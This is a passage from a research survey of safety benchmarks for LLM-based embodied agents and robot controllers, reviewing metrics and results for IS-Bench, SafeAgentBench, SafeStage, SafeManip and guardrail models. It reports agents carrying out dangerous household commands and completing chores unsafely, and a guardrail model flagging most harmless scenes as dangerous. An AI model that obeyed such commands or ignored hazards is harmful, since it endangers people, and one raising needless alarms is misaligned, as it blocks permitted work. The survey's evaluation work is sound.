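CAPSafe's combination of a check before each action and a check on the last state has an earlier formal version. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*, define a plan with actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and states $s_0, \dots, s_n$ as safe if

$$\left(\bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} c_{\text{proc}}(a_i, s_{i-1})\right) \wedge c_{\text{term}}(s_n)$$

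is true. The process constraint $c_{\text{proc}}$ applies to every action in the state where the agent takes it, and the termination constraint $c_{\text{term}}$ applies to the last state. Pouring cleaner straight onto the floor breaks the first because somebody could slip, and leaving the stove on after cooking breaks the second.

This definition covers many execution hazards without temporal logic. $c_{\text{proc}}$ depends only on one action and the state just before it, so it can forbid starting a microwave with a spoon inside. It can enforce the hygiene rule about raw chicken only if the state stores the earlier contact.

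The benchmark, SafePlan-Bench, contains 2,027 tasks in eight hazard categories. Huang and colleagues collected examples of unsafe plans, then had language models play roles such as firefighter or parent and invent similar tasks. They measured only safety on these tasks, so the results do not show how many of the unsafe plans succeeded. GPT-4's plans were safe in 82.5% of the tasks with one planning method and 83.2% with another.

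The researchers also ran 199 tests in VirtualHome, where they could measure success as well. They count a plan as successful if the home reaches the required state at any step, not necessarily the last. A plan can therefore meet a goal that requires the stove to be on, then turn the stove off and pass the termination check.

Their method for making plans safer, Safe-Align, trains a model on 1,809 pairs of plans for the same task, one safe and one unsafe. Existing VirtualHome programs supplied the safe plans, and a language model rewrote them to introduce hazards. The two plans in a pair often start with the same actions and diverge later, for instance when one turns off the stove and the other doesn't. If the first $k$ actions are the same, the score of a plan $y$ for task $x$ is

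$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\left(\mu \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid x, a_{<i}) + \sum_{i=k+1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid x, a_{<i})\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of actions in the plan, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to each action after the earlier ones, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Training adjusts the model so that the safe plan's score exceeds the unsafe plan's by a margin. The weight $\mu$, which is 0.75 in the main experiments, reduces the influence of the shared opening and concentrates training on the point where the plans diverge. If both plans had the same length, the opening would cancel out of the comparison, so $\mu$ matters only when one plan is longer, as it often is when it includes a precaution.

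The table gives the VirtualHome results as counts out of 199 plans, calculated from the published percentages. The smaller models had ordinary fine-tuning on household tasks, with or without Safe-Align afterwards.

| Planner | Successes | Safe successes | Unsafe successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt | 132 | 110 | 22 |
| GPT-4, LLM-Planner method | 120 | 108 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 139 | 131 | 8 |
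| Llama-3-8B, Safe-Align | 138 | 136 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 146 | 135 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Safe-Align | 145 | 139 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 150 | 130 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B, Safe-Align | 137 | 133 | 4 |

Huang and colleagues report that the share of successes that are safe was 8.55 to 15.22 percentage points higher with Safe-Align than with GPT-4. Part of this gain comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which GPT-4 did not have. Compared with the fine-tuned versions of the same models, Safe-Align removed between 45% and 80% of the unsafe successes but added only three to five safe ones. With Mistral-7B, much of the reduction in unsafe successes came from completing fewer tasks.

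On the 2,027 benchmark tasks, Safe-Align raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's plans that were safe from 78.6% to 86.4%. DPO and SimPO, two standard methods of training on preferred and rejected answers, reached 82.0% and 84.0%. Training on pairs of safe and unsafe plans thus accounts for most of the gain, and Safe-Align's special weighting for a smaller part. The unsafe plans in the pairs came from a model the researchers had asked to be unsafe, so they may differ from a planner's accidental mistakes.

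In these experiments, plans violated the termination constraint much more often than the process constraint, whereas execution hazards dominated in CAPSafe. The balance depends on which hazards the designers include and which rules they write. CAPSafe's scenes contain many objects that are unsafe to use, such as expired food and metal plates.

### How often the hazards would occur

In CAPSafe, 42% of GPT-4.1's successes were unsafe even with safe examples and guidelines, compared with 17% for the older GPT-4 in VirtualHome with examples in the prompt. The difference is due more to the scenes than to the models. Each CAPSafe home contains about 12 potential hazards by design, and an episode counts as safe only if the plan avoids all of them.

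The number of hazards strongly affects the share of plans that avoid them all. If a planner handles each hazard correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, it avoids all $n$ hazards with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.92$ and 12 hazards, this probability is $0.92^{12} \approx 0.37$, which is close to Gemini-3-pro's share of hazard-free plans with the basic prompt. In a home with one hazard, the same planner would be safe 92% of the time. Real mistakes are not independent, because a planner that forgets to close one door will probably forget others. Still, a safe success rate of 35.8% in CAPSafe does not estimate how often a robot would be safe in an ordinary kitchen.

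Before creating their own tasks, Huang and colleagues ran planners on the existing tasks in VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR-1K and had people judge the plans. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4's plans were unsafe in 16.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 19.8% of BEHAVIOR-1K tasks, compared with 24.4% and 28.7% for GPT-3.5. A safety reminder lowered GPT-4's rates to 11.6% and 15.5%. At these rates, a robot doing several chores a day would create a hazard most days. The models are old and the tasks are simulated, but the results show that hazards arise in standard benchmarks without anyone planting them.

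### Safety as part of the goal

Designers can also write the precaution into the planning problem, so that a plan without it fails. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in EmbodyGuard, a benchmark written in the planning language PDDL. It has 402 scenarios in which an ordinary request conceals a hazard. In one, the instruction is to boil water in a kettle, and a live wire lies on the floor nearby. The goal condition requires the kettle to be full and switched on and the wire to be no longer dangerous.

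A robot that ignores the wire misses the goal. The goal condition cannot check whether the robot unplugs the wire first, but EmbodyGuard can enforce the order by making the precaution a precondition of the risky action. The executor then stops an unsafe plan and records a failure. As a result, the benchmark does not count unsafe successes separately, and its failure rate includes both dangerous plans and plans that don't work.

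The best of 13 models, OpenAI's o1, produced a valid safe plan in 44.75% of the scenarios. GPT-4o did so in 41.75% and DeepSeek's R1-Llama-70B in 36.25%, while no model with 8 billion parameters or fewer exceeded 8%. The prompt described the required final state, so the models did not have to infer from the instruction alone that they needed to remove the hazard. The most common error was leaving out a necessary step, which accounted for 34 of o1's 55.25 percentage points of failure. Another 12.25 points were errors of form, such as using an undefined action, which provide little evidence about safety.

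EmbodyGuard also contains 541 harmful commands, such as dropping a heavy vase on a glass table. When Son and colleagues asked models to classify commands as safe or unsafe, o1 refused 96.3% of the harmful ones and GPT-4o refused 97.2%. Agents that had to produce a plan rejected a far smaller share of dangerous instructions in *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024). This benchmark tested nine agent designs on 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous, in AI2-THOR, the simulator behind ALFRED. With GPT-4 as the underlying model, none of the nine rejected more than 10% of the 300 detailed dangerous instructions. The two studies used different models and instructions, but the contrast resembles the one in CAPSafe between recognising a hazard and planning around it.

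Most of SafeAgentBench tests whether agents obey dangerous orders, rather than whether they act safely during harmless chores. If the order is "Break the Vase", the goal predicate is that the vase is broken, so an agent that meets the goal has caused the harm. A final-state test works well here because meeting the goal can be counted against the agent. By this measure, the agents carried out between 16% and 60% of the detailed dangerous tasks. Yin and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge whether each plan would work, partly because the simulator cannot represent some outcomes, such as an object getting wet.

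Fifty longer tasks in SafeAgentBench do test how an agent carries out a chore. In one, the agent has to cook a potato and then water a plant, and must turn off the burner within two steps of turning it on. A final-state test could not check that deadline. The agent KARMA completed 81% of these tasks, 70% safely and 11% unsafely. Lota-Bench completed 77%, but more than a third of its completions were unsafe.

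VestaBench, a 2025 benchmark by Sadhu and colleagues, focuses on hazards in the scene. Farag and colleagues say it evaluates household safety primarily from final states, so it can miss hazards that arise during execution.

### From a safe plan to a safe execution

A plan that is safe as written can still be dangerous when a robot carries it out. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang et al., 2025) tests the same kinds of safety rule at three stages. It first asks a model to translate rules from English into temporal logic, then checks the model's written plans in VirtualHome, and finally runs plans in AI2-THOR, where objects have positions and can collide. The rules include "If an oven is on, it must eventually be turned off" and "When a fire source is on, keep flammable objects away from it".

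Models translated some kinds of rule much less accurately than others. GPT-5 correctly translated 99.3% of the rules about order, such as the one about the oven, but only 36.7% of those about states that must never occur. Rules that apply only under a certain condition caused most of the difficulty.

In the second stage, the models received the rules in temporal logic and wrote five plans per task. For the third, Zhan and colleagues created 211 scenes in AI2-THOR. The agent has a short task in 120 scenes and a longer one from ALFRED, with added hazards, in the other 91. The text-only models wrote their actions in advance, and the simulator carried them out in order. Each table cell gives the success rate, followed by the safe success rate.

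| Model | Written plans in VirtualHome | Executed plans in AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.2%; 86.9% | 67.8%; 51.7% |
| Claude-Opus-4.7 | 88.2%; 87.7% | 60.2%; 41.2% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 85.5%; 84.6% | 55.3%; 11.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 87.1%; 76.3% | 58.0%; 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.5%; 88.8% | 54.7%; 15.0% |

The gap between success and safe success was small for the written plans in VirtualHome and wide for the executed ones in AI2-THOR. The small gap was not mainly due to giving the models the rules. Without any safety information, Claude-Sonnet-4 still had 77.3% success and 76.4% safe success in VirtualHome, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had 89.1% and 78.2%. A model can look safe on written plans if the scenes and rules give it few opportunities to fail. Execution alone does not explain the wider gap in AI2-THOR, because the tasks and hazards also differed.

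Some of the failures clearly arise during execution. In 20 tasks, the agent had to move a lit candle without bringing it within half a metre of anything flammable. None of GPT-5's 100 attempts was both successful and safe. The robot carried the flame past towels and toilet paper on a route chosen by a separate program, even though a plan to pick up the candle and put it on the counter looks harmless. In another task, the robot opened a cabinet while holding a wine bottle and knocked the bottle against the door. A written plan does not specify the path of the robot's hand, so checking the plan cannot reveal either hazard.

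Zhan and colleagues added a rule that put out the candle whenever the robot saw something flammable nearby. The rule helped when the object was in view, but most of the candle tasks still failed. Putting out the candle would also defeat the purpose if somebody had asked for light.

In AI2-THOR, safety rules in the prompt raised GPT-5's safe success rate from 22.9% to 30.8% but lowered those of Claude-Sonnet-4, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 by 5 to 9 percentage points. These three models broke the rules slightly less often but completed fewer tasks.

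Specific feedback worked better. When Zhan and colleagues showed Claude-Opus-4.7 where its actions had broken a rule and let it revise them up to three times, its safe success rate rose by 14.6 points. Feedback from a second copy of the model acting as a judge raised it by 8.5 points.

A goal inherited from an older benchmark can also conflict with the safety rules. In a VirtualHome task called "Cook some food", the goal requires the oven to be on, while a safety rule requires it to be turned off eventually. Like the rule about closing the fridge, the oven rule constrains the last state, so no plan can satisfy both the rule and the goal if the program tests the goal on that state. Accepting a plan that meets the goal at any step, as Huang and colleagues do, removes the conflict.

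The newer models in these experiments did better. In AI2-THOR, 44% of Claude-Sonnet-4's attempts were unsafe successes, compared with 19% for Claude-Opus-4.7 and 16% for GPT-5.5. None of the experiments in this section included GPT-6 Astra, which Larchenko and colleagues used in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, so the results may understate what current models can do.

GPT-5 was also tested as an agent that received a camera image after each step and chose one action at a time. It completed 54.8% of tasks this way, compared with 59.2% with actions written in advance, but its safe success rate rose from 30.8% to 42.8%. On the longer tasks, the safe success rate was 30.8% with images and 3.7% without. The agent had both more information and more chances to revise its plan, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

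## Experiments with agents that observe and act step by step

A model that writes its whole plan in advance can't plan around a hazard it can't know about. In IS-Bench, for example, the robot needs a plate for an apple, but the plate is stained and inside a closed cabinet, so the robot can see the stain only after opening the door. Some benchmarks give the agent new observations after each action, so researchers can test whether it notices such a hazard in time to act on it.

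### How IS-Bench attaches safety conditions to actions

Lu and colleagues adapted household tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K into 161 scenarios for the OmniGibson simulator. With help from GPT-4o, they first drew up 30 safety principles, such as keeping flammable materials away from burners. Some tasks already contained a relevant hazard, and the researchers added one to the others, for example by putting a bottle of oil on the stove. Annotators then ran a reference plan for every task to confirm that an agent could complete it safely.

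At each step, the agent receives the instruction, images from several cameras, a list of objects and a record of its actions. It chooses one of 18 skills, such as opening a cabinet or wiping a plate, and the simulator carries it out and returns new images. The agent ends the episode itself with a skill called DONE, which gives it time to turn off a burner after meeting the goal. BEHAVIOR's ending rule does not allow this.

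Each safety condition consists of a predicate and a trigger with a timing. For example, when the task is to cook noodles, one predicate is that the stove is off, and its trigger is turning the stove on. If the timing is "before", as it is for about a quarter of the risks, the program tests the predicate in the state just before the triggering action. If it is "after", the agent has to make the predicate true after taking the action. If the agent never takes the action, the condition doesn't count.

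### Scoring one task

For $N$ tasks, let $G_i$ be 1 if the agent meets the goal condition of task $i$ and 0 otherwise. Let $S_i$ be 1 if it satisfies every safety condition that it triggers in that task. The success rate (SR) and the safe success rate (SSR) are

$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i , \qquad \mathrm{SSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i S_i .$$

Safety recall counts conditions instead of tasks, and includes tasks that the agent fails:

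$$\mathrm{SRec} = \frac{\text{conditions triggered and satisfied}}{\text{conditions triggered}} .$$

The example below combines three of the benchmark's principles in one imagined episode, in which the agent has to cook noodles. The pot is already on the stove, and a bottle of oil is beside it.

| Step | Action | Effect on the safety conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the fridge | Triggers "the fridge is closed" (after) |
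| 2 | Put the noodles in the pot | None |
| 3 | Close the fridge | Satisfies "the fridge is closed" |
| 4 | Turn on the stove | Breaks "nothing flammable is near the stove" (before) and triggers "the stove is off" (after) |
| 5 | Wait until the noodles are cooked | None |
| 6 | Turn off the stove | Satisfies "the stove is off" |
| 7 | Move the oil to the counter | None, because the check took place at step 4 |
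| 8 | DONE | None |

The agent succeeds, but not safely, and its safety recall is 2/3. If it had moved the oil first, the episode would have been safe and the home would have ended in the same state. An agent that gave up after step 3 would have failed the task but had a safety recall of 100%, because it would have triggered only one condition and satisfied it. Safety recall is therefore hard to interpret for agents that seldom finish.

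### Results by model and prompt

Lu and colleagues tested 16 models with three prompts. One contained a general reminder to consider safety hazards. Another, labeled "safety reasoning" in the table, told the model to identify the risks and then plan steps to deal with them. The third stated the task's safety conditions outright. Each cell shows the success rate followed by the safe success rate, and the averages cover all 16 models.

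| Model | General reminder | Safety reasoning | Explicit conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 78.8%; 42.5% | 75.0%; 52.5% | 66.2%; 58.8% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 76.3%; 38.8% | 56.3%; 33.8% | 83.8%; 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3%; 33.8% | 53.8%; 33.8% | 76.3%; 67.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 77.5%; 33.8% | 67.5%; 40.0% | 76.3%; 65.0% |
| InternVL3-78B | 71.4%; 32.3% | 52.2%; 28.0% | 72.1%; 42.2% |
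| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.5%; 27.3% | 49.1%; 29.8% | 57.1%; 45.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5%; 22.5% | 22.5%; 13.8% | 30.0%; 15.0% |
| Average | 48.1%; 21.6% | 35.9%; 21.3% | 44.0%; 32.2% |

Lu and colleagues summarise the safe success rate as below 40%. The exceptions are Gemini-2.5-pro with the general reminder, and both Gemini-2.5-pro and Gemini-2.5-flash with safety reasoning. Even the lowest level of prompting mentions safety, so these results don't show how the models act when the prompt leaves it out.

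According to the paper, safety reasoning raised safety recall by an average of 9.3 percentage points and lowered the success rate by 9.4. Averaging the published table instead gives a rise of 8.6 and a fall of 12.2. Agents avoided more hazards but finished fewer tasks, and the two effects cancelled out in the average safe success rate. The proprietary models' scores are all multiples of 1/80, which suggests that they ran on 80 scenarios rather than all 161. If so, GPT-4o had 27 safe successes both with and without safety reasoning, and its unsafe successes fell from 38 to 16 only because it failed more chores.

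The safety reasoning itself is more likely to be the main cause of the lost tasks than the extra precautions are. With explicit conditions, GPT-4o took more precautions than with safety reasoning, yet its success rate was 22 points higher. The reasoning may have led the agent to focus on the wrong risks or lose track of the chore.

The difference in safety recall between conditions before and after a risky action is larger than most differences between models. Each cell below gives recall for the "before" conditions, then for the "after" conditions.

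| Model | General reminder | Safety reasoning | Explicit conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.7%; 81.5% | 44.8%; 79.4% | 94.1%; 90.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 30.3%; 90.5% | 62.9%; 84.9% | 100%; 89.0% |
| Average of 16 models | 18.8%; 60.5% | 38.1%; 64.8% | 66.6%; 67.6% |

With the general reminder, GPT-4o's overall safety recall was 61.5%. Together with its recall on each kind of condition, this implies that about 31% of the conditions it triggered were "before" conditions, and that these made up about two-thirds of the conditions it broke. Agents therefore do worst on the conditions whose timing a final-state score can't check. However, the results don't separate precautions taken too late from precautions never taken, and an extra goal predicate could catch only those never taken.

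Lu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is noticing hazards, because capable models satisfy most conditions when told about them. Their tests with extra visual information support this in part. Drawing boxes around the relevant objects in the images raised, by an average of 13.5 points, the share of risks that models could name before starting. Describing the initial scene in words raised safe success and recall on "before" conditions, although the researchers point out that a description may reveal the hazard. Captions that the models wrote themselves didn't help.

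But the explicit prompt both points out a hazard and gives the state that the agent has to bring about, so the agent doesn't have to work out a remedy. Noticing the hazard is also not enough for weaker models. GPT-4o-mini had a lower safe success rate with explicit conditions than with the general reminder, mainly because it completed far fewer tasks.

These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and current ones are much more capable. Later evidence is more limited. In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), which covers web, phone and robot agents, GPT-5 had the highest success rate on the household planning tasks, but 41% of its runs succeeded but were unsafe. RoboBrain2.0, a model designed for robots, had a higher safety rate. *SafeRelBench* (2026) tested seven agents on 507 samples and also found a substantial gap between success and safety. It paired tasks in which the danger depends on object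 placement with similar tasks in which it doesn't, and traced many failures to these spatial relations. The agents often chose a sensible action before making the scene safe for it. All of this work predates GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether "after" means "at the end"

IS-Bench sets no deadline for the conditions that an agent must satisfy "after" an action. The paper requires only that a later action resolve the condition, and the preprint's list of principles gives no time limit for the conditions the simulator checks, only a trigger for each. A robot that turns off the stove as soon as the noodles are ready therefore scores the same as one that leaves the burner on until it has set the table and washed the dishes.

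The paper requires the agent to resolve a triggered condition once, but doesn't say what happens if the agent later undoes it. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon et al., 2026), which reuses the benchmark to test safety filters for robots, describes its end-of-task conditions as having to hold "solely in the final state". For most appliances the two readings agree, because turning the stove on again, for example, triggers the condition again. They differ for the rule that a robot must store its cleaning tools away from walkways, which applies once the robot has wiped something. If a robot wipes the floor, puts the mop away, and later leaves it out in the hall, it has resolved the condition once, but the condition is false in the final state.

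Choi and colleagues are probably right about these conditions. The paper defines safe success as meeting all conditions "throughout execution and at termination", and the benchmark's public code has separate switches for process safety and termination safety. Neither the definition nor the switches show exactly how the program tests a condition, but both are more consistent with checking the last state than with searching for a later action that resolves the condition.

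They describe the "before" conditions less accurately, saying that these must hold before every action. Under that rule, an agent would fail at its first step whenever the hazard was there from the start. In their example of a safe episode, an electric blender is in the sink while the robot soaks a sponge, and the robot has to move the blender only before it wipes the sink. The trigger-based rule in Lu and colleagues' paper is the correct way to read these conditions.

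If the end-of-task reading is correct, three-quarters of the risks in IS-Bench can be checked with a final-state test that applies only if the agent took a certain action. Only the "before" conditions require checking the rest of the trace. Choi and colleagues count 59 tasks with "before" conditions, a little over a third of the benchmark.

### A separate model that checks each action

Choi and colleagues propose detecting hazards with a separate small guardrail model, EMBGuard, instead of relying on the agent. EMBGuard receives an image and a proposed action, and judges whether the action would be dangerous in that scene. If so, it names the type of risk and describes the hazard. They trained versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters on 15,100 pairs of images and actions. Many pairs show a hazard with an action that doesn't trigger it, such as moving a power strip out from under a plant instead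 of watering the plant, so that the model doesn't learn to flag every scene that contains a power strip.

General-purpose models tend to warn of danger too often. On 329 photographs of real scenes, Gemini-2.5-Pro judged 83.3% of the harmless cases dangerous. In the 59 IS-Bench tasks, it caught 88.2% of the risky steps, but only 22.2% of its warnings were correct, so a robot that stopped at every warning would make several needless stops for each justified one.

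The table shows how the guardrails handled safe steps in the same tasks and how often they described the hazard correctly when they warned of a risk.

| Guardrail | Safe steps allowed | Hazard described correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 71.0% | 35.6% |
| Qwen-3-VL-32B | 66.0% | 28.7% |
| EMBGuard, 4 billion parameters | 61.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 42.8% | 33.4% |
| EMBGuard, 2 billion parameters | 40.0% | 6.6% |

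The larger EMBGuard model gives fewer false alarms than Gemini-2.5-Pro, but not fewer than GPT-5.1. Its main advantage is its small size, which lets it make each judgment in about 0.7 seconds on a single graphics card.

Choi and colleagues then passed the guardrails' warnings to three planning models at the risky step. When a warning identified both the type of risk and the hazard correctly, the planner chose the precaution annotators had marked as correct in 90.4% of cases. This fell to 58.6% when only the hazard was wrong and to 28.4% when both were wrong. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of a good warning, because a hazard that is easy for the guardrail to identify is likely to be easy for the planner too. Giving planners correct and incorrect warnings about the same hazards would be a better test.

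Before running the guardrails, the researchers also edited some of the simulator's images. For example, they added a glow to a microwave that was on, because the original image didn't clearly show that it was. Some failures to notice hazards in IS-Bench may therefore be due to the graphics. An agent that has just turned on a microwave can check its list of past actions, but that list doesn't cover appliances that were already running.

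### Deadlines and required checks

Unlike IS-Bench, *SPOC* sets deadlines, such as turning off a tap within three steps. It also has state constraints, which resemble the "before" conditions in IS-Bench. For example, a bowl must be clean before an apple goes into it. The program tracks deadlines and state constraints during the episode, and a single violation reduces the task's main score to zero.

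The benchmark runs in AI2-THOR and restricts what the agent can see and do. The agent can walk only to objects it has already observed, so it has to search for the rest. It has one arm and can't open a cupboard while holding something. These restrictions can make a precaution harder to take, since a robot holding food has to put it down before it can close the fridge.

When the instructions included the safety constraints, GPT-5-mini completed 24.0% of the tasks safely. Adding a command that moved it directly to any object raised this to 36.0%, and also removing the restrictions on its arm raised it to 45.3%. When the instructions left out the safety constraints, GPT-5-mini scored zero and the best model, o4-mini, scored 1.3%. The benchmark has only 25 tasks, so each is worth four percentage points, although the scores are averages over three runs.

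These scores are a weaker measure of safety than they appear. *SPOC* reports no plain success rate, only the average share of sub-goals completed, which for GPT-5-mini was 38.6% when the constraints were stated and 21.0% when they were not. Many of the model's zero scores may come from tasks it would have failed regardless of safety. *SPOC* does not report the number of unsafe successes, which would settle the question.

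*EMMOE* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) scores the order of an agent's actions without any safety rules. In one of its 100 tasks, the robot has to check the fridge for bananas and put one in if there are none. The robot fails if it fetches a banana before looking, even if the banana ends up in the fridge. Checking doesn't change the home, so a test of only the home's final state could not require it.

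Their measure, Task Progress, relies on keypaths, which are ordered lists of the steps that a correct solution has to contain. A task can have several keypaths for different solutions. The program goes through the agent's actions and matches them to each keypath in order:

$$\mathrm{TP} = \max_{k} \frac{\text{steps of keypath } k \text{ matched in order}}{\text{steps in keypath } k} .$$

The agent succeeds only if it completes every step in a keypath. A designer could also use keypaths for safety by making "look inside the microwave" a required step before "turn on the microwave". But keypaths contain only what the agent must do, so leaving a tap running between two required steps would not change the agent's Task Progress.

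Li and colleagues also measure how well agents judge when to stop. They divide the number of successful episodes by the number that the agent chose to end, so an agent that often declares a task finished too early gets a low score. The score doesn't show whether an agent that stopped at the right moment for the chore had left a burner on. The IS-Bench prompt shows the agent the goal condition and tells it to output DONE once its actions have completed the task, so an agent that followed the prompt literally would stop with the burner on. The high recall on "after" conditions suggests that the stronger models usually turned it off first.

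### What interaction adds and leaves out

In step-by-step tests, the agent must find hazards in images, react to what its actions reveal and decide when to stop. Writing a plan from a full description requires none of these. The step-by-step tests don't yet show how much the chance to revise a plan improves safety. Lu and colleagues varied the prompt and the visual information, but did not have the same models write complete plans for the same tasks.

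They can also measure only some hazards. Nine of the 30 principles in IS-Bench, including storing sharp tools securely and drying a wet floor, were too hard to turn into predicates. For these, IS-Bench only tests whether models can name the risk in advance, so a robot that leaves a knife on the edge of the counter can still record a safe success. Nothing in the simulated home changes unless the agent acts, so the benchmark cannot include hazards such as a child walking into the kitchen while the stove is on. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that tests of embodied agents are still concentrated in household simulators.

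IS-Bench also leaves out physical movement. *SafeStage* describes it as a test of whether agents add mitigation steps to high-level action plans. The agents choose skills such as "place on top", and the score depends on which skills they choose and when, not on how fast the arm moves or what it brushes against.

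## Experiments with recorded robot motion

Unlike the agents in IS-Bench, vision-language-action models like those SafeVLA trains can control a robot's joints directly, many times a second. A robot controlled this way can take the right steps in the right order and still knock over a glass, and only a recording of its motion will show this. In 2026 several research groups published benchmarks that check such recordings for safety as well as task success.

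### Tasks whose direct route is unsafe

In *SafeStage*, Luo and colleagues created 97 tasks for a simulated robot arm. The robot can reach each goal in at least one direct way that violates a safety condition and at least one safe way. In 27 tasks, the hazard is present in the starting arrangement, such as a Rubik's cube underneath a smartphone and a can. In 40, it arises during the movement, such as when the robot carries a dumbbell past a pair of glasses. In the remaining 30, it is in the result, such as a bottle left too close to the edge of a shelf.

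The safety test depends on the type of hazard. If the hazard is in the starting arrangement, the program checks whether the robot made the arrangement safe before committing to move its target. Lifting the cube counts as commitment, so the robot has to remove the phone and the can first. Gripping the cube counts only if it disturbs the stack. If the hazard is in the movement, the program checks for unwanted contact, insufficient clearance and displaced objects. If the hazard is in the result, it checks whether the object is stable and well supported after the extra five seconds of simulation.

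Luo and colleagues tested four controllers without training them on these tasks. Each controller attempted every task 30 times with each of three prompts, for a total of 11,640 attempts per prompt. With the plain instruction, the robots met the goal in 33.7% of attempts but did so safely in only 9.8%, so 71% of the successes were unsafe. The table shows the results by type of hazard.

| Location of the hazard | Success | Safe success | Unsafe share of successes |
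|---|---|---|---|
| Starting arrangement | 30.5% | 3.8% | 87% |
| Movement | 34.8% | 17.1% | 51% |
| Result | 35.2% | 5.6% | 84% |

The 71% shows that the controllers seldom found the safe route when the obvious one was unsafe. The researchers chose scenes of this kind, so the figure does not estimate how often these robots would succeed unsafely in an ordinary home. The controllers had the fewest safe successes when they had to deal with another object before moving the target. The language-model agents in IS-Bench had a similar weakness, often missing precautions that had to come before a risky action.

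Detecting hazards in the result doesn't require a record of the whole motion. A final-state test could find many of them if it ran five seconds later and also checked for stability.

The next table compares the controllers when the prompt included a general reminder about safety. The reminder changed each controller's rates of success and safe success by less than two percentage points. The last three columns show how often the robot broke the safety condition, whether or not it met the goal.

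| Controller | Success | Safe success | Violations: starting arrangement | Violations: movement | Violations: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 | 53.4% | 15.3% | 87.5% | 67.0% | 58.9% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 42.1% | 12.4% | 95.2% | 70.8% | 61.9% |
| DreamZero | 28.9% | 10.0% | 89.3% | 61.4% | 45.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 10.3% | 2.8% | 93.2% | 69.0% | 38.2% |

GR00T had the fewest violations on tasks where the hazard lay in the result, but Luo and colleagues suggest that this is partly because it rarely reached the point of placing the object. Their totals support this explanation. Across the four controllers, 82% of successful attempts at these tasks were unsafe, compared with 34% of failed ones. GR00T succeeded in 10.3% of its attempts overall. If it succeeded about as often on these tasks, those average rates would make about 39% of its attempts unsafe, which is almost exactly its actual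 rate.

### Ordinary tasks and chances to cause harm

In *SafeManip*, Huang and colleagues looked for hazards in tasks not designed to be dangerous. They added monitors to 50 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365 and 40 tabletop tasks from LIBERO, two established benchmarks. They ran five existing controllers on the kitchen tasks and seven on the tabletop tasks, with 50 attempts per task. The monitors are automata built from 20 temporal-logic rules in eight categories, which include collisions, unstable grasps, bad releases, contamination from raw food and reaching into half-open drawers.

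A robot that does little has few chances to break a rule, so the main measure divides violations by triggers. For a rule $\varphi$, it is

$$\frac{V_\varphi}{N_\varphi},$$

where $N_\varphi$ is the number of times the rule came into force and $V_\varphi$ is the number of violations. Suppose one robot picks up ten objects and drops one, while another picks up two and drops one. Both have one violation, but their rates are 0.1 and 0.5.

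Counting violations also requires changing the monitor, because the automaton for the hygiene rule described earlier stays in its Violated state forever and can't record a second mistake. Huang and colleagues pair every rule with a recovery condition. When a grip becomes unstable, for example, the monitor records the violation, waits for the robot to recover, and then starts again. This lets it count repeated mistakes and measure how long each one lasts.

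Depending on the controller, between 29% and 42% of attempts in the kitchens broke at least one rule, compared with 3% to 27% at the table. In the kitchens, the share rose from 12% for tasks that need a single skill to 60% for the longest tasks. Longer tasks offer more chances to break a rule, but that explains only part of the increase, because violations per trigger also rose, from about 0.03 to 0.075.

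Contacts, including collisions, were the most common trigger in the kitchens, at 8 to 19 per attempt, while releasing an object triggered its rule only about twice. The two categories were about equally risky per trigger. The OpenVLA controller, which ran only on the tabletop tasks, had the most trouble with contact, at 0.128 violations per trigger. For $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, much of the risk was in containment, which means getting food, liquid or objects into the intended container.

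Contamination was the only category with more than one violation per trigger (between 1.15 and 1.96). The rate can exceed one because a robot that has touched raw food can break the rule several times before it is clean again. Huang and colleagues attribute these violations to the tasks, which script the contamination, rather than to the controllers.

Failed attempts had between 1.7 and 7 times as many violations per trigger as successful ones, depending on the controller and the benchmark. The exception was plating and serving food, where there were about 0.10 violations per trigger among successes and 0.06 overall. In those tasks, robots often reached the goal through unsafe contact, and a final-state score would count those attempts as full successes.

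The study gives mixed evidence on whether more capable controllers are safer. On the tabletop tasks, controllers with higher success rates had fewer violations per trigger, with a correlation of −0.99. In the kitchens, they tended to have more, with a correlation of +0.66, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the most capable controllers can be the least safe. But with only five controllers, a correlation at least as strong as the one in the kitchens, in either direction, would occur by chance more than a fifth of the time.

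One comparison covers three training methods for the same controller, GR00T N1.5. The success rate rose from 17.8% with general training alone to 54.7% with the most successful method, but the robot didn't become safer overall at each opportunity for a violation. Violations per trigger stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. The robot's grasps became more stable, but its containment errors per trigger roughly doubled.

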